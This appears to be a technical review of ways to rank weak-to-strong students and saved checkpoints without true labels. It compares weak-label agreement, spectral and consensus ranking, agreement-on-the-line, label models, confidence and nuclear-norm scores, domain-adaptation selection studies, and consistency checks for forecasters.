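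Among models with above-average training accuracy, those with below-average susceptibility had an average test accuracy of 76%, compared with 71% for those with high susceptibility. Test accuracy within the first group still had a standard deviation of about six points, so the method is better at finding a promising group than at ordering the models within it. The method also helped on three datasets with natural labeling errors. Applying it to students of a weaker model is riskier, because a student can learn a systematic rule behind the supervisor's errors without becoming quicker to memorize random labels.

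### Why the type of error matters

A student can reproduce wrong training labels by memorizing them or by learning a rule that generates them, and the two affect held-out agreement differently. Memorizing errors on particular training examples doesn't help the student match the supervisor's errors on new ones, and it may make the student's answers less reliable, so agreement tends to fall along with accuracy. A learned rule also applies to new examples. If a supervisor mislabels every sarcastic review as positive and the student learns to do the same, it will match the supervisor on held-out sarcastic reviews, so agreement will rise while accuracy falls.

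Burns and colleagues tested this by training students on sets of labels that had the same error rate but different errors. When they flipped labels at random, students often kept improving throughout training. With the errors of a real weak model, students often improved at first and then began to learn the errors. When they flipped the labels of the longest texts, which is an easy rule to learn, this overfitting started much sooner. A developer therefore can't tell from an estimate of the supervisor's accuracy alone whether agreement will rank checkpoints correctly.

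Burns and colleagues also tried to make imitation as easy as possible by adding the supervisor's opinion to the end of every question. Average PGR fell from about 20% to 0.2% with naive finetuning, and from about 80% to 4.6% with the confidence loss. These students have a $c$ close to 1 and a $d$ close to 0. Most of them have nearly the same accuracy, and agreement will rank any student that departs from this pattern near the bottom. Burns and colleagues think that human errors may be easy for future models to imitate, since those models learn from so much human writing. Agreement would then be a worse guide than in present experiments.

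Toner and Storkey's results depend on class-preserving noise, meaning that the correct label remains the most likely one for every example. When they gradually raised the noise rate, noisy and clean early stopping gave nearly the same accuracy until this condition failed, and diverged immediately afterward. The condition fails at the 90% limit from earlier for random errors on ten classes, but it failed at 33% when errors were concentrated on particular pairs of digits.

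A weak supervisor breaks this condition even if it is right on 90% of all examples. A trained model normally gives the same answer each time it sees the same example, so wherever it is wrong, the wrong label is the only one that appears. Agreement can still work, because a student doesn't learn a separate answer for every input. It generalizes across examples it treats as similar, and if the weak labels are mostly right within each such group, the student will tend to learn the right answer for the group. Agreement can mislead when the supervisor consistently gets a large group of similar examples wrong.

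Many artificial noise models leave out this kind of error. In *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels*, Ma, Hou and colleagues (2025) designed one to resemble human mistakes. They train a model on clean images and use its predictions to choose a plausible wrong label for each image. But they draw each image's chance of being mislabeled at random, regardless of the image's difficulty. A test of model selection with noisy labels on such data would probably be too optimistic about weak supervisors, because their mistakes tend to fall on particular kinds of difficult examples.

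### Stopping a run and choosing among saved checkpoints

Early stopping and checkpoint ranking are different problems, though they may use the same score. To stop early, a developer has to decide during training, without knowing how later checkpoints will turn out, whereas a developer who has saved the checkpoints can compare all of them at the end.

Toner and Storkey's experiments show this difference. They stopped a run when validation accuracy had not improved for ten epochs, then went back to the best checkpoint up to that point. On a ten-class photograph dataset with class-dependent errors, this rule did worse than training to the end for all six loss functions, even when it used clean validation labels. With one of the losses, stopping on clean labels reached 85.4% and the full run reached 89.6%. Clean labels did not prevent this because the rule ended training during a plateau, before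 the better checkpoints. Ranking all the saved checkpoints by clean accuracy would have selected one about as good as the last, or better.

Toner and Storkey mention that this can also happen when noise is low, around 5%. Accuracy can peak, fall and then rise to a second, higher peak, and a stopping rule with low patience stops before reaching it.

This also limits what we can conclude about ranking from the 93%. Both versions of early stopping used only the part of the run before they stopped, and in several settings they achieved identical average accuracies, probably because they had picked the same checkpoints. The result shows that noisy labels can replace clean ones in that stopping rule, but not that they would order all the checkpoints of a full run correctly.

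In weak-to-strong training, a developer who waits for agreement with the weak labels to peak often trains too long. The student may already have passed its best accuracy by then, as in the invented run above. Saving checkpoints from the start preserves the better student, but the developer needs a score other than agreement to identify it.

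## Does agreement among several models give a better order?

A developer who has trained many students can also rank them without labels, by how often each one agrees with the others. If the students' errors are independent, an accurate student will usually agree with the others more often than an inaccurate one, because two correct models give the same answer. The method stops working when the students have learned the same mistakes, as students of one supervisor tend to do.

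### From agreement to a ranking

Parisi, Strino and colleagues (2013), in *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data*, worked out a method for tasks with two classes. They code the two possible answers as +1 and −1 and compute the covariance of each pair of models, which measures how strongly their answers go together. Let $\pi_i$ be the balanced accuracy of model $i$ (its average accuracy on the two classes), and let $b$ be the share of one class minus the share of the other. If the models' errors are independent within each class, the covariance of models $i$ and $j$ is

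$$q_{ij} = (1-b^2)(2\pi_i - 1)(2\pi_j - 1)$$

Each model contributes one factor, $2\pi-1$, where $\pi$ is its balanced accuracy. The factor is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect model. A matrix of products of these factors has rank one, meaning that every row is a multiple of the same list of numbers. The leading eigenvector is that list, up to scale, so sorting the models by their eigenvector entries ranks them by balanced accuracy.

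Suppose three models have accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70%, the classes are equally common, and each model errs equally often on both. The developer sees only that models 1 and 2 agree on 74% of examples, models 1 and 3 on 66%, and models 2 and 3 on 62%. Because each model gives both answers equally often, the covariance is twice the agreement minus one, or 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. If $v_i$ is the unknown factor for model $i$, then

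$$v_1^2 = \frac{q_{12}\,q_{13}}{q_{23}} = \frac{0.48 \times 0.32}{0.24} = 0.64$$

so $v_1$ is 0.8. The same step gives 0.6 and 0.4 for the other two models, and these convert back to accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70%.

The factors −0.8, −0.6 and −0.4 would produce the same covariances but the opposite order, so the developer has to assume that most of the models beat chance. Knowing the class shares matters less. If 90% of examples belonged to one class, every factor would shrink to 60% of its size, and a developer who assumed an even split would estimate balanced accuracies of 74%, 68% and 62%, which are far too low but in the right order.

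With more models and a finite sample, no set of factors fits all the covariances exactly. The diagonal of the covariance matrix also doesn't follow the product formula, because it contains each model's own variance. Parisi and colleagues therefore find the factors that best fit the other entries, use them to fill in the diagonal, and compute the eigenvector. The remaining error shrinks as one over the square root of the number of unlabeled examples.

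It is simpler to rank models by their average agreement with the others. In the example, these averages are 70%, 68% and 64%. This method always gives the same order as the eigenvector if errors are independent and equally common in two balanced classes, and the rest of the pool is better than chance on average.

Parisi and colleagues simulated 100 classifiers with balanced accuracies between 30% and 80%, using 600 unlabeled examples. The most accurate classifier had the largest entry in the eigenvector at least 80% of the time and one of the five largest more than 99% of the time. But the simulation made the classifiers' errors independent, and their accuracies had a spread of about 14 points, much wider than in most comparisons of students.

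They then applied 33 standard learning algorithms to 17 real datasets. On some datasets, the covariance matrix was close to rank one, with the largest eigenvalue making up more than 80% of the total. That share averaged only 51% on datasets with many poor classifiers, and many classifiers made identical errors on datasets with very sparse or high-dimensional inputs. This happened even though each algorithm learned from a different subset of the labeled data, which should make the classifiers less alike than students trained on the same weak labels. The tests on real data mainly measured how well the method combined the classifiers' answers, so they give little evidence about the full order.

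### When students have copied the same supervisor

Students R and S from the previous section share a supervisor. R is 84.5% accurate, while S, which repeats 90% of the supervisor's errors, is 72.3% accurate. Suppose a developer compares R with three students like S, and the students' mistakes are otherwise independent. Any two of the three imitators agree on 93.2% of examples, and R agrees with each of them on 78.5%. Each imitator's average agreement with the other three students is then 88.3%, while R's is 78.5%, so ranking by agreement puts the most accurate student last, almost ten points behind the others.

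The spectral method does no better. If the classes are balanced, it estimates accuracies of 96.5% for the imitators and 80.6% for R. The covariances fit the rank-one pattern perfectly, so a developer who checked for dependence by looking for a second large eigenvalue would not find one. The method correctly detects a common source behind the answers, but that source is mostly the supervisor. Its 96.5% estimate for the imitators is close to their 96.3% agreement with the weak labels.

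Average agreement can rank imitators above better students even when imitators are a minority. Two students like R agree with each other on only 79.0% of examples, hardly more than R agrees with an imitator, because each repeats a different part of the supervisor's errors. If the pool contains two imitators, there must be at least 32 students like R before average agreement ranks the better students first.

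Parisi and colleagues analyzed a related problem, in which a "cartel" of classifiers follows a target other than the truth. The covariance matrix then has rank two. If the target is unrelated to the truth, the leading eigenvector has nonzero entries only for the stronger group, where a group's strength is the sum of $(2\times\text{accuracy}-1)^2$ over its members. Accuracy is balanced accuracy, measured against the truth for honest classifiers and against the target for cartel members. Twelve honest classifiers at 75% have a strength of 3.0, while four cartel members at 95% have a strength of 3.24. The cartel members would therefore rank above the honest classifiers, even though they make up only a quarter of the pool.

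In simulations where a cartel made up 33 of the 100 classifiers, the spectral method still found the best classifier at least 80% of the time. Weak supervisors are a harder case in one respect, because their labels are mostly right. Good students therefore agree with the imitators on most examples, which makes the two groups hard to tell apart.

A formula from Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Errors and Estimating Accuracy on Unlabeled Data with Self-training Ensembles*, shows how much overlap in mistakes it takes to reverse a ranking. Suppose a developer ranks two students by how often each agrees with a third model, the referee, on a two-class task. If the referee's error rate is $e$, the difference in agreement is

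$$(1-2e)\times(\text{difference in accuracy}) + 2\times(\text{difference in covariance})$$

where the covariance measures how much more often the student and the referee are wrong on the same examples than independent models would be. With another student like S as the referee, R's higher accuracy adds 5.4 points to its lead in agreement. But S shares so many more mistakes with the referee that the covariance term subtracts 20.2 points, and S ends up 14.7 points ahead.

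### Retrained copies and agreement-on-the-line

Two retrained copies of a network have been found to agree about as often as each is right. A developer could therefore also rank configurations by training each one twice with different seeds and measuring how often the two copies agree.

A student, however, is trained on the supervisor's labels, so if the finding carries over at all, agreement between copies should track accuracy on the *weak* labels. The table below shows this calculation for the three students from the previous section, assuming that each copy repeats a different random part of the supervisor's errors.

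| | True accuracy | Weak-label agreement | Agreement between two copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student R | 84.5% | 78.5% | 79.0% |
| Student S | 72.3% | 96.3% | 93.2% |
| Student T | 64.0% | 64.0% | 55.6% |

Agreement between copies ranks S first, as weak-label agreement does. Real copies probably share many errors, which would raise their agreement further.

Agreement-on-the-line applies when the data changes, for example from daytime photographs to night-time ones. Across many models, accuracy on the new data often rises in a straight line with accuracy on the old data. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) states that accuracies follow a line if and only if the agreement rates between pairs of models do, and that the two lines have the same slope and intercept. A developer can therefore find the line from unlabeled data and use it to estimate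 each model's accuracy on the new data from its accuracy on the old data.

In this simple form, the method doesn't improve the order, because a rising line keeps the models in the order they had on the old data, for which the developer needed true labels. The method can only help the developer judge whether that order still applies. In weak-to-strong training, the old data could be easy questions that people can check, and the new data could be hard questions they can't. If the students' agreement rates on easy and hard questions fall on a line, that is some evidence that the order on easy questions carries over. But inherited errors also raise agreement on the hard questions, so the line could be misleading there.

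*Agreement-on-the-Line* reports the pattern across many neural networks and datasets but does not claim it is universal. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* describes a counterexample in which researchers divided images by how much blue they contained. This changed the balance between common and rare features, which according to their theory should make agreement and accuracy diverge. Even when the line fits well, models still scatter around it, and that scatter can be larger than the differences between students with similar accuracies.

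### Tests on models without a common supervisor

Outlier detectors score how unusual each data point is. In *A Large-scale Study on Unsupervised Outlier Model Selection*, Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2021) trained 297 detectors on each of 39 datasets and tested methods for picking one detector per dataset without labels. Some methods judged each detector on its own, for example by how clearly its scores formed two clusters. Consensus methods compared detectors with one another, and one of them ranked detectors by their average similarity to the rest.

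The measure was average precision, which is higher when true outliers receive the highest scores. Picking a detector at random gave an average of 0.342. All the consensus methods did significantly better, averaging 0.371 to 0.404, but none of the stand-alone methods did. Comparing a detector with the whole pool gave slightly higher averages (0.395 to 0.404) than comparing it only with versions of the same algorithm that used other settings (0.379 to 0.384), though most differences between consensus methods were not significant.

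The practical gain was small. Isolation forests, one family of detectors, averaged 0.399 with randomly chosen settings, and no consensus method was significantly better. A developer could have trained one isolation forest and skipped the other 296 models. A better selection method could still have improved on this, because a random isolation forest was only about as good as the 84th-best detector on each dataset.

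These detectors were much less alike than students from one grid. They came from eight families of algorithms based on different principles, and they used no labels, so they could not inherit a supervisor's errors. The pool's composition may also have helped, because isolation forests were the strongest and largest family, with 81 of the 297 models. In a weak-to-strong grid, the largest family could easily be naive finetuning.

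The self-training ensembles of Chen and colleagues address shared mistakes more directly. Their method trains several models on the same labeled data as the model under test and counts an error wherever the majority of them disagrees with it. It then adds those examples to the training data with the majority's answers as labels, gives them a low weight and retrains the ensemble, for five rounds in total. This is meant to make the ensemble disagree with the tested model on more of its mistakes, since models that share those mistakes would overestimate its accuracy.

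On 59 pairs of training and test datasets in five groups, the main version had an average error of 1.8 to 3.5 percentage points, depending on the group. Estimates from average confidence were off by 5.4 to 40.4 points. This is good evidence that the method can estimate accuracy, but the main tests used a fixed model on changing data and didn't check whether the method puts many models in the right order. An error of two or three points would also be too large for ranking most students, unless the error was the same for all of them.

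The training labels were also correct. If an ensemble learned from weak labels, its members and the student under test could all repeat the supervisor's errors. The method would then miss those errors in the first round, and later rounds would have little to build on.

### Models trained on the same weak labels

The eight networks in *Weak Supervision Performance Evaluation via Partial Identification* are closer to a weak-to-strong grid, because they all learned from the same weak labels and differed only in number of neurons, learning rate and regularization strength. The learning rates differed by a factor of 100, as did the regularization strengths, so some networks may still have been much worse than others.

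Here the agreement is among several sources of weak labels, such as keyword rules. A statistical model called a label model estimates how reliable the sources are and uses their answers on an example to estimate the probability that each possible label is correct. One estimator scores each network by its expected accuracy under these probabilities. Two others use the lowest and highest accuracy the network could have, given the label model and the network's answers. The table compares these estimators with ranking on 100 true labels, using the average rank correlation with test accuracy over ten seeds.

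| Task | Label model | Lower bound | Upper bound | 100 true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics (AG News) | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.76 |
| Film reviews (IMDb) | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| Word relations (SemEval) | 0.88 | 0.87 | −0.84 | 0.62 |
| Chemicals and proteins (ChemProt) | 0.49 | 0.75 | −0.66 | 0.06 |
| Question types (TREC) | 0.44 | −0.32 | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| Spam comments (YouTube) | 0.17 | 0.38 | −0.42 | 0.58 |
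| Business reviews (Yelp) | −0.31 | 0.01 | −0.50 | 0.45 |
| Average | 0.50 | 0.49 | −0.06 | 0.47 |

On average, the label model ranked the networks about as well as 100 true labels did, which is respectable for an estimator that uses none. But its rankings ranged from nearly perfect to worse than random, and a developer without labels couldn't have known which to expect. Still, on all seven tasks, even Yelp, the network it picked was within about two points of accuracy of the one picked with 100 true labels.

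On the news task, both bounds ranked the eight networks well, even though such bounds can give a poor estimate of accuracy. For another classifier trained on the same dataset, they ran from 42% to 90%.

On seven other tasks, the paper ranked 40 candidates by F1 score, a measure that combines missed positives and false alarms, and the label model's correlations were between 0.81 and 1.00. These candidates also differed in their threshold for calling an example positive, from 0.2 to 0.8. That probably made their scores much easier to tell apart, so the tests with eight networks are the better guide to ranking similar students.

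Even those results require several weak sources, because with a single supervisor there is no agreement to learn from. The label-model score also assumes that, once the sources' answers are known, the input contains no further information about the true label. A student can do better than the best combination of its supervisors' answers only if that assumption is false, so the score is least justified for the students that developers most want to find.

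### Choosing the models to compare

Apartsin and Aperstein (2026), in *CoEval*, had a panel of language models grade the answers of thirteen other models to science and reasoning questions with known answers. They gave more weight to judges that agreed with the rest of the panel, and to questions on which the models' scores differed more. Using both weightings instead of a plain average of the grades raised the Spearman correlation with the true ranking from 0.88 to 0.95. By Kendall's tau, about five of the 78 pairs of models were in the wrong order, down from about nine. Weighting only the questions gave a Spearman correlation of 0.94, and weighting only the judges gave 0.92.

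The thirteen models ranged from GPT-4o to Llama-3.2-1B, so they differed far more in ability than students with the same size and supervisor would. That spread could explain much of the high correlation. The agreement was also among judges grading the answers, whereas the other methods compare the ranked models' own answers.

Apartsin and Aperstein's stress test of the panel is more informative about students. They added bad judges to four competent ones and measured how well the combined grades matched a reference measure of quality. Six judges that graded at random didn't make the weighted grades worse, because they didn't agree with one another. Five judges that shared one systematic error received all the weight and reversed the ranking. Apartsin and Aperstein therefore recommend choosing judges from different companies, whose errors are less likely to coincide.

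Students trained by the same supervisor are more like the five judges who share an error. Training more seeds of one method makes this worse because each new student adds a vote for the same mistakes. A developer can reduce this effect by giving each method one vote, however many seeds it has, but students trained with different methods can still inherit the same errors from the supervisor.

It may be better to compare each student only with students of other supervisors. Suppose the referee is a student with 75% accuracy whose supervisor makes errors unrelated to those of the supervisor R and S share. R then agrees with the referee on 67.3% of examples and S on 61.2%, so R correctly ranks above S. By the formula above, S would overtake R only if its error covariance with the referee were more than about 3 points higher than R's. When the referee was another student like S, S's covariance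 was 10 points higher than R's.

The benefit depends on how different the supervisors are. Two sizes of the same pretrained model may fail on many of the same difficult examples, so a human expert or a model from another family would probably make a better second supervisor.

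## Do confidence and consistency scores give a better order?

Agreement scores compare a student with its supervisor or with other students. A developer can also score a student on its own, by how confident it is in its answers or how consistent those answers are with one another. An accurate student should usually score well on both. But training can raise either score without improving accuracy, and some training methods do this more than others.

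### Scores computed from a student's probabilities

Suppose a student gives example $i$ a probability $p_i(k)$ of belonging to class $k$, and there are $n$ unlabeled examples and $K$ classes. Average confidence is the mean probability of the student's top answer:

$$\text{confidence} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} \max_k\, p_i(k)$$

A student is calibrated if the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time, and likewise at every other level. Average confidence then equals accuracy. Average entropy uses all the probabilities instead of only the highest:

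$$\text{entropy} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\sum_{k} p_i(k)\log p_i(k)$$

Entropy is zero when the student is certain and highest when it considers every class equally likely, so it should fall as accuracy rises.

Two other scores use labeled validation data to correct for overconfidence. The difference of confidences starts from a student's validation accuracy and subtracts the drop in its confidence on the new data:

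$$\text{DoC} = \text{Acc}_{\text{val}} - (\text{confidence}_{\text{val}} - \text{confidence}_{\text{new}})$$

Average thresholded confidence (ATC) sets a confidence threshold so that the share of validation examples above it equals the validation accuracy. If a student is right on 80% of the validation examples, the threshold is the confidence level that 80% of all the validation examples exceed. ATC then estimates the student's accuracy on new examples as the share of them above the same threshold.

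When the only validation labels in weak-to-strong training are weak ones, validation accuracy is weak-label agreement. If the new examples are also of the same kind as the validation examples, the student's confidence is about equal on both, and DoC and ATC reproduce weak-label agreement. They therefore also count errors the student inherited from the weak labels as correct.

Dispersion scores look for a different sign of trouble, which is a student that gives too many examples the same answer. The simplest is class entropy, the entropy $H(\bar p)$ of the student's average probabilities $\bar p$. Information maximization (IM) subtracts the average entropy from it:

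$$\text{IM} = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_i H(p_i)$$

IM is high when a student is sure about each example but uses all the classes over the whole set. The nuclear norm rewards the same combination. It arranges the probabilities in a matrix $P$, with one row per example and one column per class, and adds up the matrix's singular values, which measure how far the rows extend in different directions. Deng and colleagues scale it so that the maximum is 1:

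$$\text{nuclear norm} = \frac{\lVert P\rVert_*}{\sqrt{\min(n,K)\,n}}$$

With two classes, a student that is always certain and predicts each class equally often scores 1. One that is always certain of the same class scores 0.71, and one that always gives each class a probability of 50% scores 0.5.

### Ranking image classifiers on unfamiliar pictures

Deng and colleagues tested twelve such scores on three collections of image classifiers. The first contained 180 models trained on ImageNet photographs and 90 models that match pictures to text. They ranked these on six unfamiliar test sets, including sketches and blurred photographs. The second contained 65 networks trained on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. The third, WILDS, covered tumor detection in tissue slides, pictures in different artistic styles, and photographs from wildlife cameras (iWildCam). The table gives Spearman's rho between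 ten of the scores and true accuracy, with signs adjusted so that higher is better.

| Score | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | WILDS | Average | iWildCam alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.91 |
| Entropy | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.85 |
| ATC (uses validation labels) | 0.94 | 0.79 | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| DoC (uses validation labels) | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.91 |
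| Class entropy | 0.49 | 0.84 | 0.27 | 0.53 | −0.42 |
| Class transport distance | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| IM | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.42 | 0.68 | −0.19 |
| Nuclear norm | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Confidence optimal transport | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| SoftmaxCorr | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.62 |

Class transport distance compares how often a model chooses each class with the expected class shares. Confidence optimal transport makes a similar comparison using the full probabilities. SoftmaxCorr checks whether the model keeps the classes apart, and it estimates the class shares with a separate vision-language model.

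The nuclear norm had the highest average rho and scored at least 0.72 on all 13 test sets. Average confidence varied far more, and on CIFAR-10 images with heavy artificial noise its rho was only 0.05, compared with 0.94 for the nuclear norm. The tissue slides may be the most relevant test for weak-to-strong training because they have two classes, as many weak-to-strong tasks do. On the slides, rho was 0.19 for average confidence and 0.77 for the nuclear norm.

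The results are similar for weighted tau. The nuclear norm averaged 0.90 on ImageNet, 0.84 on CIFAR-10 and 0.75 on WILDS, while ATC averaged 0.92, 0.82 and 0.39. ATC's strong results on ImageNet are partly due to the true validation labels. On a test set collected to resemble the original ImageNet, its rho was 0.99, probably because the order by validation accuracy was already nearly right.

Some of the dispersion scores work poorly when classes are uneven. The wildlife photographs cover 182 categories of very different sizes, so a good model should choose some far more often than others. Class entropy and IM penalize that and ranked the 66 models partly backwards. The nuclear norm, confidence optimal transport and plain average confidence still ranked them well. Deng and colleagues also made the classes gradually more uneven, but they tested one fixed model on many test sets. Average confidence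 tracked accuracy throughout, while the nuclear norm became less reliable once the rarest class had less than 40% as many examples as the most common one.

These results are encouraging for the nuclear norm, but they come from models that vary widely in design, most of which were trained on correct labels. Accuracy would vary much less across a grid of students that share one pretrained model.

### Choosing hyperparameters and checkpoints in domain adaptation

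Research on unsupervised domain adaptation comes closer to the task of choosing among students, because developers have labels for one kind of picture, the source, but must choose hyperparameters and checkpoints for another kind, the target, without labels. In the audit of a million checkpoints described earlier, Musgrave and colleagues measured rank fidelity with a version of Spearman's rho that gives more weight to checkpoints with a high score or a high true accuracy. The table shows averages over tasks, with the checkpoints of all ten training algorithms pooled.

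| Score | 18 office and household object tasks | 12 DomainNet tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on labeled source pictures | 0.87 | 0.76 |
| Match between predicted classes and clusters | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Nuclear norm on target pictures | 0.57 | 0.83 |
| Entropy on target pictures | 0.44 | 0.65 |
| Soft neighborhood density, best version | −0.75 | −0.73 |

The second score measures how well clusters of the model's internal representations of the pictures match its answers. The last one, soft neighborhood density, is higher when each picture's representation is close to many others. A model that gives every picture the same representation therefore scores high, however poor its answers are.

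A score that correlated well with accuracy could still select a poor model. On the DomainNet tasks, source accuracy had an average correlation of 0.76, but it tended to rank the unadapted model first. For six of the ten algorithms, selecting by source accuracy therefore gave almost exactly the unadapted model's accuracy on all twelve tasks. When one of these algorithms, DANN, adapted a model from clip art to photographs, the best runs reached 53.8% accuracy, but the selected ones reached only 44.1%. A similar failure in weak-to-strong training would be to choose the student that differs least from its supervisor.

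Musgrave and colleagues also calculated how much accuracy was lost by using a score instead of true labels to choose five runs. The average loss was between 1.7 and 6.3 points, depending on the algorithm. These figures are somewhat optimistic because they use the score that turned out to have the best average correlation for each algorithm.

An earlier study by the same group, *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2021), used IM to choose models after discarding those with poor source accuracy. The published accuracy losses average about 7 points when IM chose only the hyperparameters and checkpoint for a given algorithm, and about 14 points when it also chose the algorithm. Part of the increase is expected because the best model in a larger pool is usually better. Even so, the loss from letting IM choose the algorithm was larger than the accuracy differences between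 most of the algorithms.

In the same study, on every task, soft neighborhood density selected models that were no better than guessing. Reversing the score helped, but not enough. On one of the office tasks, the reversed score selected a model with 65.8% accuracy when one with 95.4% was available. Even when a score has a strong negative correlation with accuracy, reversing it may still put the wrong model first.

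Many of the candidates in these studies were very poor models, which makes a high correlation easier to get. When Musgrave and colleagues used the true labels to remove every model that was worse than the unadapted one, the average correlations of their scores dropped below 0.3. *SKADA-Bench* (2024) tested hyperparameter selection and found that entropy, soft neighborhood density and a score that reweights source errors each had a Pearson correlation of at most 0.06 with accuracy, compared with 0.98 for selection with true target labels. Some other scores correlated well with accuracy, but a model with a nearly perfect score could still have an accuracy anywhere between 50% and 100%.

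### Why more confidence can mean less accuracy

As an example, two students are trained on a task with two equally common classes. Student N, trained with an ordinary loss, gives 94% confidence on half of the examples and 74% on the other half. It is right at those rates, so its accuracy and average confidence are both 84%. With the same loss, student C would have given 90% and 70% confidence and been right at those rates, for an accuracy of 80%.

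Now suppose that C's loss also rewards confidence, and that this squares the odds of each answer. C's answers stay the same, but odds of 9 to 1 become 81 to 1, so 90% confidence becomes 98.8%, and 70% becomes 84.5%.

| | True accuracy | Average confidence | Average entropy | Nuclear norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student N, ordinary loss | 84% | 84.0% | 0.40 | 0.85 |
| Student C, ordinary loss | 80% | 80.0% | 0.47 | 0.82 |
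| Student C, confidence-raising loss | 80% | 91.6% | 0.25 | 0.92 |

With the ordinary loss, all three scores rank N above C. The confidence-raising loss reverses the order on all three. The nuclear norm's dispersion component doesn't prevent this, because both students use the two classes equally often.

If N had also been trained with the confidence-raising loss, its average confidence would have been 94.3%, and it would have ranked above C again. Like a shared bias, a change that affects every student in the same way can leave the order intact, but a change that affects only some students acts like a specific bias. Confidence therefore ranks students more reliably when they share a loss.

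Several ordinary training choices can change a student's confidence without a matching change in accuracy. Longer training often makes a student more confident in answers it already gave. Training on a weak label of 70% produces a less confident student than training on the same label rounded up to 100%. The confidence loss reinforces a student's own predictions, so ranking by confidence would probably favor it over naive finetuning even for the smaller students, where it did slightly worse.

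Average energy, one of the scores Deng and colleagues tested, is especially sensitive to such differences. It is calculated from a model's raw outputs before they become probabilities. It tracked one model's accuracy across test sets fairly well, with an average $R^2$ of 0.80, but when it was used to rank different models, rho averaged only 0.42. This is probably because each model has its own scale for raw outputs, which stays fixed when only the data changes.

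Comparing students within one method helps only if the method's settings don't alter confidence. In their audit of a million checkpoints, Musgrave and colleagues randomly varied the weight of each algorithm's special loss terms. On the office and household tasks, the nuclear norm had a correlation of 0.92 among runs of ATDOC, an algorithm that trains on its own guesses for the target pictures, but only 0.43 among runs of an algorithm that directly maximizes the nuclear norm. A large loss weight may raise the score whether or not the answers improve, but this can't fully explain the low correlation, because the correlation was just as low for several algorithms that don't train on the nuclear norm, such as DANN at 0.42.

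Weak labels add a problem that domain adaptation doesn't have. A student trained on weak labels may become calibrated to those labels instead of the truth, and its average confidence then equals the rate at which it agrees with them. Student R from earlier would then have an average confidence of 78.5%, while student S, which is less accurate but imitates the weak labels more closely, would have 96.3%. Ranking by confidence would put S first, even though both students were trained with the same loss.

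Choosing the best-calibrated student instead doesn't help. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization*, measured calibration on labeled pictures of the kinds used in training, then tested the chosen checkpoints on a new kind. On a set of household objects, the checkpoint with the lowest calibration error was the untrained starting point in about 95% of runs. Choosing by calibration error gave about 2% accuracy, compared with 61% when they chose by validation accuracy. An untrained classifier can be well calibrated if it gives all 65 categories about the same low probability and is right about that often.

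Liu and colleagues got better results by keeping only the checkpoints within half a point of the best validation accuracy, then ranking those by the quality of their probabilities. Across 360 runs, this rule changed accuracy on the new kind of picture by an average of +0.2 points (interval −0.06 to 0.50). The checkpoints it selected had better probabilities but were not clearly more accurate.

### Consistent answers

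A student's answer should not change when a developer rewords the question or swaps the order of two options. If it does, at least one of the answers is wrong. With two options, consistency therefore limits accuracy. Let $c$ be the share of questions on which the student chooses the same option in both orders. On the remaining questions it is right exactly once, so its accuracy averaged over the two orders is at most $(1+c)/2$. For example, a student with 60% consistency is at most 80% accurate.

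High consistency gives no such assurance, because the student may hold the same wrong belief in both orders. Let $k$ be the share of questions on which it is consistently right and $w$ the share on which it is consistently wrong. Then

$$\text{consistency} = k + w, \qquad \text{accuracy} = \frac{1 + k - w}{2}$$

Suppose one student has $k = 75\%$ and $w = 5\%$, and chooses by position on the other 20%. Its consistency is 80% and its accuracy is 85%. A second student has $k = 70\%$ and $w = 28\%$, so its consistency is 98% and its accuracy is 71%. Ranking by consistency puts the second student first, although it is less accurate. In general, ranking by consistency orders two students correctly when they differ more in $k$ than in $w$.

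Errors that a student inherits from its supervisor are likely to add to $w$. A student that has learned to label sarcastic reviews as positive will probably do so however a developer words the question. A student that doesn't copy the supervisor's errors, but hasn't fully learned the right answers, may be less consistent but more accurate.

Consistency among probabilities can be a more demanding test. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) asked language models for the probabilities of future events and checked them against ten logical rules. For example, the probabilities of an event and its negation should add up to 1, and the probability of A times the probability of B given A should equal the probability of both A and B. These checks don't need answers, so they can be applied to forecasts before the outcomes are known.

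To measure how badly a forecaster breaks a rule, Paleka and colleagues treat its probabilities as betting prices and calculate the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against them. If the forecaster gives an event a probability of $p$ and its negation a probability of $q$, the guaranteed profit is

$$V = -2\log\left(\sqrt{p(1-q)} + \sqrt{(1-p)q}\right)$$

This is zero when $p + q = 1$. It is about 0.01 for probabilities of 50% and 60%, and Paleka and colleagues count any value of 0.01 or more as a failed check.

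They compared consistency with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The forecasters used eight language models, from Llama-3.1-8B to o1-preview, with and without step-by-step reasoning. More consistent forecasters tended to have better Brier scores on both sets of questions. For some rules, including the one about conditional probabilities, the correlation was above 0.9, while other rules gave little information.

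A forecaster that always answers 50% may show why the rules differ so much. Its answers are uninformative, but they pass seven of the ten checks, including negation. They fail the conditional rule because the forecaster gives 50% for both events together, when the rule requires 50% times 50%, or 25%. A developer who wants to rank students by consistency should therefore choose checks that an uninformative student can't pass.

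Paleka and colleagues left out forecasters with a Brier score worse than 0.25 because they would have inflated the correlation. But the remaining models still varied widely in ability and had not all learned from the same supervisor. The correlation of 0.9 is therefore good evidence that consistency can separate strong forecasters from weak ones, but much weaker evidence that it can rank similar students.

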